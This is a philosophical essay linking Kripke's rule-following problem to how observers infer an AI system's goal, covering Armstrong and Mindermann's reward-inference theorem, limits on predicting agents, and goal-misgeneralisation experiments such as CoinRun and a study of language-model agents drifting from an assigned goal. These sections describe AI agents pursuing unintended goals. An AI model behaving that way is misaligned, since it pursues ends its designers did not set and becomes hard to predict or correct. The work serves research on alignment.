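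Explaining why speakers have special authority about their own meanings is harder, because they have none about which properties are natural. A defender of Lewis could say that the same presumption applies to the words people use to report their meanings. If "plus" means plus in a person's sums, it also means plus when they say "I mean plus", so the report is true. This explains why the report is reliable, though perhaps not why the speaker seems to understand what the report rules out.

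Carla Merino-Rajme argued in 2015 that even if Lewis's theory picks out the right function, it fails Kripke's other condition, which is that the fact must show why the person is justified in answering "125". The natural properties lie outside the person, who may never have heard of them, so it is hard to see how they could justify anything from the person's point of view. The objection is serious for anyone who accepts a demanding version of the condition. It matters less if Reiland is right that the mind's basic representations need not guide anyone, and it hardly matters for a delivery robot.

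### When two interpretations tie

Davidson thought that ties between interpretations were harmless, like the difference between the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without conflicting. Dennett thinks the comparison hides real disagreement. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of a woman named Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will take her own life. Each counts some of her actions as noise, and neither can improve by studying the other's successes. If Brown is right about the most important case, Jones can treat it as one of the misses he expected. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them described Ella's real beliefs.

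There is still a fact about what Ella will do, and someone might be able to predict it from a sufficiently detailed study of her brain. But to use that study, Brown and Jones would have to give up the easy predictions that come from talking about beliefs. In an earlier essay, Dennett described two people who agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. He says there is no answer to which program the machine is really running. Two engineers could disagree in the same way about whether the toy robot made a mistake at the blue door.

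Lewis was less willing to accept this. In 1974 he allowed some indeterminacy, for example in the desires of a confused compulsive thief, whom no interpretation fits perfectly. But he wrote that a proof that two very different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly would only show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". Naturalness was the kind of constraint he had in mind, or at least the kind he later found. Yet he admits in his postscripts that if the best schemes tie and conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. They may also be indeterminate if it is unclear which kind Karl belongs to. That could easily happen with trained networks, since a network can be grouped with its exact copies or with every network of the same design, whatever its training.

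### What the interpreter may look at

Dennett sees no general need for the interpreter to look inside the robot, though representationalists would expect it. He points out that a printer could produce a picture of bars by drawing clean bars and adding specks, or by scattering dots in blurry bands and sharpening the edges. Even someone who knew which process was used could reasonably describe both pictures as bars. Similarly, a person's behaviour might show a clear pattern of beliefs even if the brain contained nothing like Fodor's inner sentences. Dennett thinks internals matter as a basis for other, more laborious predictions.

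Lewis counts inner states as data, since the physical facts about Karl include everything in his head. He interprets an inner state by what typically causes it and what it causes, so a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. He says that whether the states resemble sentences is "beside the point". On this account, the variable RED is evidence about the robot's goal if it responds to red doors and helps steer the robot towards them.

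Lewis's simplified proof tests an interpretation only against what the subject does after each possible course of evidence. By that test, two robots that would always move alike given the same evidence have the same goals, even if one plans its route from a stored goal and a map while the other looks up every movement in an enormous list. Lewis's fuller account can distinguish them, because the robot that uses the list may have no state that plays the role of a belief about where a door is.

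## The views that communal practice settles it, or that meaning cannot be explained further

Dispositionalists, representationalists and interpretationists all look for a fact that makes a person mean plus and not quus. Kripke calls the response he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf a sceptical solution because it accepts that there is no such fact and tries to show that people can go on talking about meaning without one.

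### Agreeing with other people

Kripke asks when people are willing to assert "Jones means addition by '+'" and what use it is to them, rather than what would make it true. They assert it when Jones's answers agree with their own often enough, especially on simple sums, and when his wrong answers aren't bizarre, as 5 would be for 68 + 57. Smith, who forgets to carry, answers 28 to 19 + 19, but works through the columns much as everyone else does. Other people can therefore say that Smith means addition and makes mistakes. Such statements are useful because anyone who lends money wants to know whether the borrower adds or quadds.

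Kripke thinks that such talk makes no sense for a person considered apart from any community. Miller (2020), in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, explains why with the case of someone who has been alone since birth. This person would say "125 is correct" and "125 seems correct to me" in exactly the same circumstances, whenever they felt confident in answering 125. Nothing in their practice separates being right from seeming right. In a community the two can differ, because other people may disagree. Simon Blackburn replied that a solitary person could disagree with their own past self, for instance by checking old marks and symbols. He added that a community has the same problem as the individual, since whatever seems right to everyone will count as right.

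### New cases and shared mistakes

According to Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, Kripke takes the sentence "If Jones means addition by '+', then Jones will answer 125 to 47 + 78" to express a test for membership of the community of people who use "+". If Jones gave a bizarre answer, the others would stop saying that Jones means addition. Until then, as Miller puts it, saying so expresses their trust that Jones will answer as they would. This reverses the ordinary view that if Jones means addition, this already settles what Jones should say to a sum that nobody has ever done. Kripke treats the agreement in people's answers as a brute fact about human life, with no deeper explanation.

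Kripke rejects the view that an answer is correct because the community gives it. A theory that defines the sum of two numbers as whatever nearly everyone would answer is, he argues, just dispositionalism applied to a whole community. Blackburn points out that a community's dispositions are finite too, so they also fit skaddition, a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to add. And if everyone forgot to carry, the theory would make 28 the correct answer to 19 + 19.

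The sceptical solution does not have this consequence, because it includes no theory of what makes answers correct. Suppose the people who all forget to carry count out two heaps of nineteen marbles, get thirty-eight, and start to say they used to be wrong. Kripke can accept this as an ordinary use of "wrong", but he can't point to any fact that made them wrong before someone counted the marbles. Anyone who thinks there must have been such a fact will find the sceptical solution unsatisfying.

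### Does denying the facts undermine itself?

If no fact makes it true that Jones means addition, the sentence "Jones means addition" seems to be either false or not a statement of fact. Boghossian argued that both options are incoherent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops his argument against each.

An error theory holds that all such sentences are false. Its model is J. L. Mackie's view that moral judgements are false but worth keeping because some of them help people to cooperate. Similarly, one could advise people to keep saying "Jones means addition" whenever Jones's answers agree with theirs, even though the sentence is false. But this advice is a norm, and an error theorist about rules holds that nobody ever follows or breaks a norm, so they can't coherently offer it.

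According to the other option, non-factualism, such sentences do something other than state facts, such as welcoming Jones into the community. "Let's write a fugue!" likewise expresses a plan rather than stating a fact. Suppose that Glenn says it. Presumably he uses it correctly if he plans to write a fugue. A sceptic can propose that this holds only until some future date, after which he uses it correctly if he plans to write a novel. Glenn's finite record fits both standards. So some fact must determine which standard governs even a sentence that states no fact, but the non-factualist has denied that there are facts of this kind.

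Wright argues that the sceptical argument threatens more than talk of meaning. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means and on how the world is, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are apparently none about truth either. This would apply to the sceptic's own conclusion. The sceptic could also ask what makes it true that people connect "Jones means addition" with the conditions that Kripke describes.

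Miller defends Kripke by treating those conditions as only the circumstances in which people are disposed to assert a sentence. Describing these dispositions does not require a standard that the sceptic could reinterpret. The philosopher Barry Stroud had objected that mere agreement with the community is too unspecific, because Jones could agree with other people's use of a sign whether it meant plus or times. Miller replies that a community disposed to say "'+' means addition" would answer 125 to 68 + 57, whereas one disposed to say "'+' means times" would answer 3876, so Jones can agree with only one of them.

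Miller admits that this defence raises a problem, and considers it the most pressing one for the sceptical solution. Dispositions to assert sentences contain no notion of correctness, so Kripke would have to derive correctness entirely from things that lack it, and seems "to conjure something out of nothing". If the conditions for assertion are standards, the sceptic can attack them, and if they are only habits, it is hard to see how anyone could be wrong.

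George Wilson avoids the charge of incoherence by reading Kripke's conclusion more narrowly. On his reading, the sceptic refutes only the idea that speakers first pick out a property, such as being green, and then use it as a standard that fixes every correct use of a word in advance. There can still be facts about meaning, but of a different kind, because what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". The word may therefore have no settled application to some new cases until people have dealt with them. Critics object that this makes correctness depend too much on what people happen to decide, or that the sceptic can still ask which meaning has been settled at any given time.

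Allan Gibbard takes the non-factualist option further by extending expressivism from ethics to meaning. Expressivists in ethics explain moral claims by the states of mind they express, such as plans, and not by moral facts. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that expressivism about ethics takes for granted that plans have content, and so needs a direct account of content. An expressivist account of content would therefore assume what it is supposed to explain. Gibbard replies that if hedonists are right, being good consists in being pleasurable, which is a natural property, but the claim that it does is still ethical and may express an attitude. Meaning plus by "+" could likewise consist in something natural, while the claim that it does expresses a plan. This lets Gibbard combine natural facts about meaning with expressivism, but it doesn't explain what gives the plan its content, which was Hattiangadi's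 question.

### Meaning as a basic fact

Non-reductionists hold that people really do mean plus and that no one can explain this without mentioning meaning or understanding. Some of them think Kripke's problem rests on a confusion. John McDowell, following Wittgenstein, blames the assumption that understanding always requires an interpretation. Anyone who accepts it faces a regress in which each interpretation needs another, unless they imagine one that magically needs none. McDowell rejects the assumption and says that someone who follows a signpost simply acts as they have been trained to act, within a custom of following signposts. He regards this custom as already governed by rules, so the training he has in mind is more than training in movements.

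Stroud thinks the sceptic makes a demand nobody could meet. The sceptic wants facts that a person could recognise without understanding any language, and rules for getting from those facts to the correct use of words. But following such rules would already require understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that asking what makes some uses of a word correct need not be a demand for instructions that a speaker could consult. McDowell and Stroud have a good answer to the regress of interpretations, but they leave this simpler question unanswered.

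Boghossian's answer is that facts about content are real and irreducible. He defends this view for thoughts but finds it implausible for words. His argument from the finitude problem implies that if meaning is determinate, it does not even supervene on other facts, so two people could be alike in every respect that doesn't involve meaning and still mean different things. Most people would find that hard to accept, but a non-reductionist can hold that meaning always depends on other facts and still deny that anyone can explain it in terms of them.

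#### Is a primitive state mysterious?

Kripke found such a primitive state mysterious because it would have to cover infinitely many sums and because people would somehow know they were in it. Colin McGinn replies, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "lack of a theory of a phenomenon" is not a good reason to doubt that it exists. Boghossian adds that Kripke would need a proof that no satisfactory account of how people know what they mean is possible, and that he has not given one.

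Wright argues that ordinary intentions have both features that Kripke found mysterious. Suppose a landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses. This intention covers any number of trespassers the owner has never thought about, just as "all metals conduct electricity" covers any number of pieces of metal. The owner also knows what the intention is without working it out from evidence.

Wright also questions Kripke's requirement that a person derive what they meant from other facts about themselves. A sceptic could similarly doubt that someone saw rain yesterday and let them cite damp ground, newspaper reports and what they now seem to remember, but not the fact that they saw it. They could have all this evidence without having seen rain. By Kripke's method, it would follow that there is no fact about what anyone has ever seen. Wright argues that the person should be allowed simply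 to remember seeing rain, and likewise to remember what they meant by "plus". He concedes that the ordinary notion of intention might be incoherent, but he thinks Kripke has not shown this.

These replies show that Kripke dismissed the primitive state too quickly. They do not explain how a person can know an intention so directly, but Wright later proposed an explanation. On his view, a person's best judgement about what they intend determines what they intend. If a child climbs the fence to fetch a ball and the landowner judges that they never intended to prosecute children, that judgement helps to make it so. This would explain why people have authority about their own intentions even in cases they had not considered. But a judgement has content too, and Wright takes the notion of judgement as basic. Boghossian holds instead that contents do not depend on what people judge them to be.

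Boghossian and Wright have since questioned how a rule can guide anyone. Boghossian argues that a person must infer what a rule requires in the present case, and that inferring is itself following a rule, which leads to another regress. Wright concludes that in the most basic cases people are not really guided by anything. Miller, drawing on McDowell, replies that a trained person applies a rule directly, without a further inference. If so, training explains much of how people follow rules, although Miller thinks that philosophy cannot explain in more basic terms what training in a rule involves.

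#### Finding something to say

Hannah Ginsborg offers a partial explanation of meaning, on which someone means something by a word if they are disposed to use it in certain ways and also take those uses to be appropriate. A child who continues 2, 4, 6 with 8 can feel that 8 is the appropriate next number without having first grasped the rule "add 2". This distinguishes the child from a machine that merely prints 8. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a pattern of uses that someone finds appropriate still seems to fit more than one meaning. For example, nobody has such a feeling about a sum too long to take in, so the sense of appropriateness does not seem to rule out skaddition.

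Claudine Verheggen, following Davidson, looks for a necessary condition for meaning and doesn't claim that it is sufficient. She argues that to have thoughts or a language, a person must be aware that they could be mistaken, and that this awareness can come only from using language with another person about a world they share. The two people need not mean the same things by their words. In Davidson's example, the comic character Mrs Malaprop says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets, and her listener understands her. If Verheggen is right, someone who had never talked with anyone else couldn't mean anything. But two people who have talked together may each mean either plus or quus, so her condition doesn't determine which they mean.

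### What an observer could predict

The communal view settles which door is right for the parcel robot if its users would all reject a parcel left at the blue one. But they could agree on that before the robot moved, and their agreement wouldn't let them predict where it would go. A person can usually be trusted to answer new sums as other people would, because people have similar training and similar natural ways of responding. The robot's past deliveries all matched what its users wanted, but they would have matched whether it was heading for red doors or for the nearest ones.

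Someone who knows an irreducible intention can use it to predict behaviour. A neighbour who knows what the landowner intends can expect a prosecution when a stranger climbs the fence, provided that the owner notices, remembers the intention and hasn't changed their mind. The neighbour can learn the intention by asking the owner. The robot's engineers can't ask the robot, so they would have to infer its goal from its dispositions or its internals, and non-reductionists don't offer a method for doing so.

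Prediction also depends on how a system goes wrong. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, distinguishes what a rule requires from the state of a person who follows it. In one example, a person follows the rule of taking a pill every six hours but has a watch that runs fast, and so takes one every five hours. This is a mistake under the rule, but an observer who knows the rule and the watch's error will predict it. Similarly, engineers who know that the state RED steers the robot, and that its camera registers orange as red in dim light, can predict that it will sometimes stop at an orange door, whether or not its users would call that door the right one.

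## Whether complete knowledge of behaviour would fix a goal

The parcel robot's engineers can watch it but don't know its goal. Suppose they fed it every image its camera could produce and recorded how it moved in response to each one. This record would be the robot's complete policy, and they could use it to predict everything the robot will ever do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that even this record would not reveal the robot's goal unless the engineers also assumed something about how well it pursues goals.

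### Splitting a policy into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. Such programs usually assume that people choose the best available action, apart from random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A program therefore has to infer both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it.

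A reward function, *R*, represents what the person or robot wants by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner, *p*, is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, well or badly, so it includes all of the system's skills and biases. If π is the policy, then

*p*(*R*) = π

The engineers know the policy π and want to find the reward function *R*, but they don't know the planner *p* either. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and trying to work out one of them. Every reward function fits π given a suitable planner, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce π anyway. The complete list of movements is therefore compatible with wanting to reach red doors, to reach near doors, or to throw every parcel down the stairs.

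Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy at all. Here they are for the toy robot when the near door is blue and the red door is further away:

| Planner | How it chooses | Reward for going to the blue door | Reward for going to the red door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Produces the robot's policy whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
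| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

All three planners send the robot to the blue door, as its real policy does. The pairs can be extended to other situations by choosing suitable rewards. The indifferent planner is paired with a reward of 0 for everything, so on this description the robot wants nothing. The greedy planner is paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the robot actually does, so the robot always wants to do what it is doing. The anti-greedy planner is paired with a reward of −1 for whatever the robot does, so the robot always does what it wants to avoid.

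The anti-greedy trick works for sensible goals too. Every planner has an opposite, which treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards. So the same policy fits a robot that wants red doors and is good at finding them, and a robot that wants to avoid red doors and is perfectly bad at avoiding them. Asking the robot what it wants wouldn't help, because its answers are actions that the policy already includes.

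A machine that tried to help without knowing the goal could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function for which its results fall short of the best possible by at least half of the largest shortfall any machine could produce.

Kripke's sceptic relied on sums that a person had never done, but the engineers' list covers every case. The engineers still lack a standard for telling the robot's successes from its mistakes, so they face a mathematical form of the error problem.

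### Why the simplest explanation need not be right

The degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be when simplicity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. This is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Scientists usually deal with contrived hypotheses by preferring simpler ones, but that preference would not rule out these pairs, even though they look contrived.

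Anyone who has a program for a planner and a reward function can get the policy from it with one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. And anyone who has a program for the policy can build a degenerate pair from it with a few more lines. For the greedy pair, these lines give a reward of 1 to the action that the policy would choose and 0 to the others, and then pick the action with the highest reward. If *c* and *d* stand for the lengths of these short additions, then for any pair that fits the policy,

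*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(π) + *c* ≤ *K*(any fitting pair) + *c* + *d*

Turning a planner and reward function into their opposites also takes only a few lines of code. So the descriptions "wants red doors and finds them" and "wants to avoid red doors and always fails" are almost equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that a sensible description of a human being is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to include everything the person does and how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers apparently influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and the same person may change their mind, so a sensible description contains judgements that the policy doesn't supply. The argument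 is weaker for the toy robot, whose whole policy follows from two weights. A sensible description of the robot might be as short as any other, but the opposite description would be just as short.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, with a small change to the planner's inputs, the degenerate pairs remain among the simplest even if one also counts a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but one could get around this by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

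People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as more or less rational. Assuming that a robot usually succeeds at easy tasks, for example, would rule out the explanation that it keeps arriving at red doors while trying to avoid them. Lewis's principle of charity is an assumption of the same kind. These assumptions can't come from observation, because every combination of goal and rationality that fits the robot's policy predicts the same movements.

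### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about what one can derive from a policy. A policy might still determine a goal when combined with a general principle that applies to every system, so the theorem doesn't show that two robots with the same policy could have different goals. Similarly, a spectator can't work out who won an unfamiliar board game from a record of the moves, but two games with the same rules and the same moves must have the same winner. An interpretationist can say that charity is one of the rules that determine what goal a system has. The dispute is then about whether there is one correct set of rules, which no theorem about policies could settle.

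A policy also contains only dispositions to act. Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism includes dispositions to feel and think, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. This reply is stronger for people than for a delivery robot.

The part of the theorem about simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could make the sensible planner and reward function the simplest pair by designing a language in which a single character stands for them. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, which can express a few basic operations briefly, but they admit that there is no agreed account of what makes a language reasonable. I don't think this solves the engineers' problem, because a language designed to make sensible goals short would have the missing assumptions built into its vocabulary.

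The theorem also leaves out the system's internals. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She might want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would know which goal she had.

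The two procedures in this example agree on this hand but would differ on others. If Bob had been playing timidly, the Alice who wants money would still have called, and the Alice who wants Bob to win would have folded. So the example doesn't show that internals can distinguish goals that a complete policy could not. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that reading the procedure works only if the labels inside it mean what they seem to mean, which was the difficulty with the variable named RED.

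In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong calls knowledge of a system's policy "black-box" knowledge and knowledge of the steps inside it "white-box" knowledge. "Structured white-box" knowledge also includes what each part does, with labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences". Many programs can produce the same policy, and Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide to choosing among them but a poor guide to choosing the labels. Under the simplest labelling, the "preferences" may be only a channel for signals, and almost everything else may count as the part that selects actions, which brings back the indifferent planner.

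His remedy is to add assumptions about what preferences are like, for example that they change more slowly than beliefs. With enough of these assumptions, perhaps only something that is clearly a preference would fit. He acknowledges that in people, beliefs, preferences and biases may be too entangled for this to work.

### Predicting a choice when the goal is known

Engineers rarely know a system's complete policy. They have usually seen the system in some environments and want to predict its behaviour in others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer could do this under generous assumptions. The observer knows the system's goal, the system always chooses what it expects to serve that goal best, and the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed. The observer doesn't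 know the rest of the system's world model, meaning its picture of what causes what.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to make as many patients well as possible. Patients are of five hidden types, all equally common. Blood pressure is either 1 or 0 and affects how the treatments work. The table lists each type's result, "well" or "ill", first under A and then under B. Model M and Model N are two world models the system might have.

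| Hidden type | Usual blood pressure | Usual result (A / B) | Pressure fixed at 1, Model M (A / B) | Pressure fixed at 1, Model N (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill / well | ill / well | ill / well |
| 2 | 0 | ill / well | ill / ill | well / ill |
| 3 | 0 | well / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
| 4 | 1 | well / well | well / well | well / well |
| 5 | 0 | ill / ill | ill / well | well / ill |
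| Share who get well | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models fit all the observations, and both recommend B for ordinary patients. Suppose that every patient also takes a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Patients of types 1 and 4 had that pressure anyway, so the models agree about them. But nobody has seen what happens to the other types at that pressure. Under Model M, B would help 80% of patients and A only 20%, so a system with that model would choose B. Under Model N, A would help 80% and B only 40%, so a system with that model would choose A. The observer can't tell from the record which drug the system will choose.

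Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule an action out. In this example, the observer can rule out A only if B's worst possible score is higher than A's best possible score. The worst case for B is that it fails for everyone whose pressure was not already 1, and the best case for A is that it works for all of them. Writing *z* for a blood pressure of 1, the condition for ruling out A is

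*P*<sub>B</sub>(*z* and well) − [*P*<sub>A</sub>(*z* and well) + 1 − *P*<sub>A</sub>(*z*)] > 0

Here *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the proportions of patients observed under each treatment. The left side is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out A. With the treatments swapped, it is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8, so the observer can't rule out B either. Whenever the condition fails for an action, some world model that fits all the observations makes that action the best choice. A more general version accounts for whatever else the system knows about the patient.

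The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common. Suppose 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and patients with this pressure who got well made up 80% of all patients under B but only 10% under A. The left side would then be 0.8 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6, and the observer could be sure the system would not choose A. Watching the system in several environments can also narrow the possibilities. But if the system's only information is that something has changed, and nobody knows how, the observer can't rule anything out.

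The assumption that the observer knows the system's goal matters a great deal. Suppose instead that the system has its own goal, and the observer knows only that the system counts at least 90% of measurably well patients as successes. In the example, the guaranteed lower limits on one treatment's advantage over the other then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about how the system's goal relates to the measured one, both limits fall to −1, and the observer learns nothing about what the system will choose.

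These are worst-case results, which give a strange world model as much weight as a plausible one. An observer with good reasons to prefer one model can still make a prediction, but it isn't guaranteed to be correct. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, this one arises because some behaviour hasn't been observed. Anyone who could test the medical system on patients taking both drugs would see which treatment it chose.

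### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The best-known example of a wrongly learned goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers trained an agent to fetch a coin in CoinRun, a simple video game with enemies and obstacles, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

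When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another team, reports a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere in a level.

An agent's success rate can mislead us about its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin could be elsewhere. That rate need not reflect even a moderate interest in coins, because a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent's small advantage could have come from being better at staying alive.

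*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. If mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, a mouse that always goes to the corner scores almost as well as possible, so training that accepts nearly perfect scores may accept this mouse. The researchers instead keep choosing mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, so a mouse that ignored the cheese would face more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In their experiments, this method resisted the wrong goal better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. It also requires that engineers can train the mouse in mazes that expose the wrong goal and reward the right behaviour there.

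Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict how a goal would generalise. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some of the agents on another object. Finally, they tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. Training had not determined how the agents should choose between these objects, so they might have chosen erratically.

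The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to calculate a score for each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. They were right 89.73% of the time. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But in an earlier maze experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour over shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So there seems to be no general rule about which feature a network will prefer.

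Training history helped predict these preferences. The values an agent learned in its first round of training often persisted through the second and made it less likely to value new features. Brown and Young's explanation applies easily to the toy robot, whose score for a door is *ar* + *bn*. Suppose the correct door is both red and the nearest, and training raises both weights equally until that door scores 4. If both weights start at 0, each ends at 2. But if earlier training has already given redness a weight of 4, the correct door scores 4 from the start, so the weight for nearness stays at 0 and the robot will later ignore a near blue door.

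Brown and Young's full model is similar but has ten features, some of which the agent learns faster or confuses with others. They fitted it to agents with one round of training, and it then successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. The setting was simple, with small maze-running networks that each had a single training run. A version of the model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well.

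These experiments show why sensible goals are useful even though degenerate ones fit the same policy. Someone who has seen only some of an agent's choices can use the scores to predict the rest. The greedy pair doesn't help with this, because writing down its reward function requires already knowing what the agent will do. But the opposite pair, in which the agent wants to avoid high-scoring objects and always fails, predicts as well as the sensible one. Choosing between those two therefore still requires an assumption about the agent's competence.

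### A different goal or a failed attempt

The CoinRun agent seems to want to reach the end of the level, but one could also say that it wants the coin and can't recognise it away from the right-hand wall. In slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers distinguish its behaviour from a failure of capability, which they illustrate by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees. Their formal definition depends on whether the agent's path is more typical of something pursuing a reward or of a device with no goal. To judge this, they have to assume which reward functions are likely before seeing the behaviour, and how a goal-seeking agent would behave. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

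*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the related objection that the two kinds of failure overlap in agents that set their own targets. Such an agent has to judge whether and how it can reach a target, which is itself a skill. A robot that overestimated how hard it was to reach the red door might choose the blue one, and an observer could blame either its goal or its judgement.

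Language models raise the same question. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to minimise emissions until they recognised that a threshold had been passed, and then maximise profit. Most of the models correctly identified the new goal but failed to keep to it. They could be described as still having the old goal, or as having the new one and pursuing it badly. Their correct identification of the new goal favours the second description only if what a model writes about its goal is better evidence of that goal than what the model does.

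Addition avoids one difficulty, since everyone agrees on the right answers. Accuracy collapsed when Barman and colleagues tested language models on sums longer than the ones the models had trained on. The table gives the percentage of sums that each model got completely right. The number in each model's name is its size, so SmolLM-135M has about 135 million weights and Lucie-7B about 7 billion.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
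|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column positions | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

Barman and colleagues argue that the models had not learned the rule for addition. A system that had learned it might make more mistakes on longer sums because of limited memory, but its accuracy should decline gradually. A sudden collapse in accuracy just beyond the lengths used in training suggests that the system had learned patterns that hold only for those lengths, much as quus matches addition only for small numbers.

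I don't think the collapse settles this. A network can have a sharp limit on what it can take in, and a model that can't keep track of a twenty-first digit will fail however well it knows how to carry. The result with column positions gives this some support. Giving the model information about which digits line up, but nothing about carrying, raised its accuracy on the longest sums from 0% to 34.20%. But the researchers also trained the model with this information, so it may have learned a different procedure from the start. They acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate the ability to represent longer numbers from the ability to add them.

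It would help to know what the wrong answers were. Someone who followed quus would answer 5 to every large sum, whereas someone who had lost their place would probably give scattered answers. The percentage of correct answers doesn't distinguish the two. The case of Smith, who always forgets to carry, showed that even a regular pattern of errors would not be conclusive.

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. The results don't show what the strongest current systems can do, because these are open models of modest ability by late-2026 standards and the researchers had switched off the Qwen models' "thinking" mode.

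The written steps were often wrong even when the answer was right. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 had correct steps. Asked for 55900 + 40560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the result, reached a final step that would have given 100000, and then correctly answered 96460. It must have reached that answer some other way, and the researchers would have to examine the computation inside the network to find out how.

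## Whether a physical mechanism fixes which function a system computes

Looking inside a system seems an obvious way to find out which rule it follows. Kripke considered a reply to his sceptic in which a person builds a machine that adds, and says that by "+" they mean whatever function the machine computes. The machine's gears or circuits produce its answers without interpreting anything, so the sceptic seems to have nothing to reinterpret.

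Kripke asks what "the machine" refers to. If it is the program, written on paper, then the sceptic can reinterpret its instructions, just as he reinterpreted "count". If it is the physical object, it is finite, so there are infinitely many sums it will never give. Its wires can also melt or its gears slip, and it then gives answers that nobody would accept as sums. To say that it computes addition, we have to dismiss these answers as malfunctions, but an answer is a malfunction only relative to what the designer meant the machine to compute. A designer might even have intended the gear to slip, in which case the slip would not be a malfunction.

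A calculator with a two-digit display shows 22 for 12 + 10. For 68 + 57 it shows 25, because there is no room for the 1 in 125. The calculator may be adding and its display cutting off the answer, in which case 25 is wrong. Or it may be adding modulo 100, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 100, in which case 25 is right. Both descriptions predict the same display for every pair of numbers anyone could enter.

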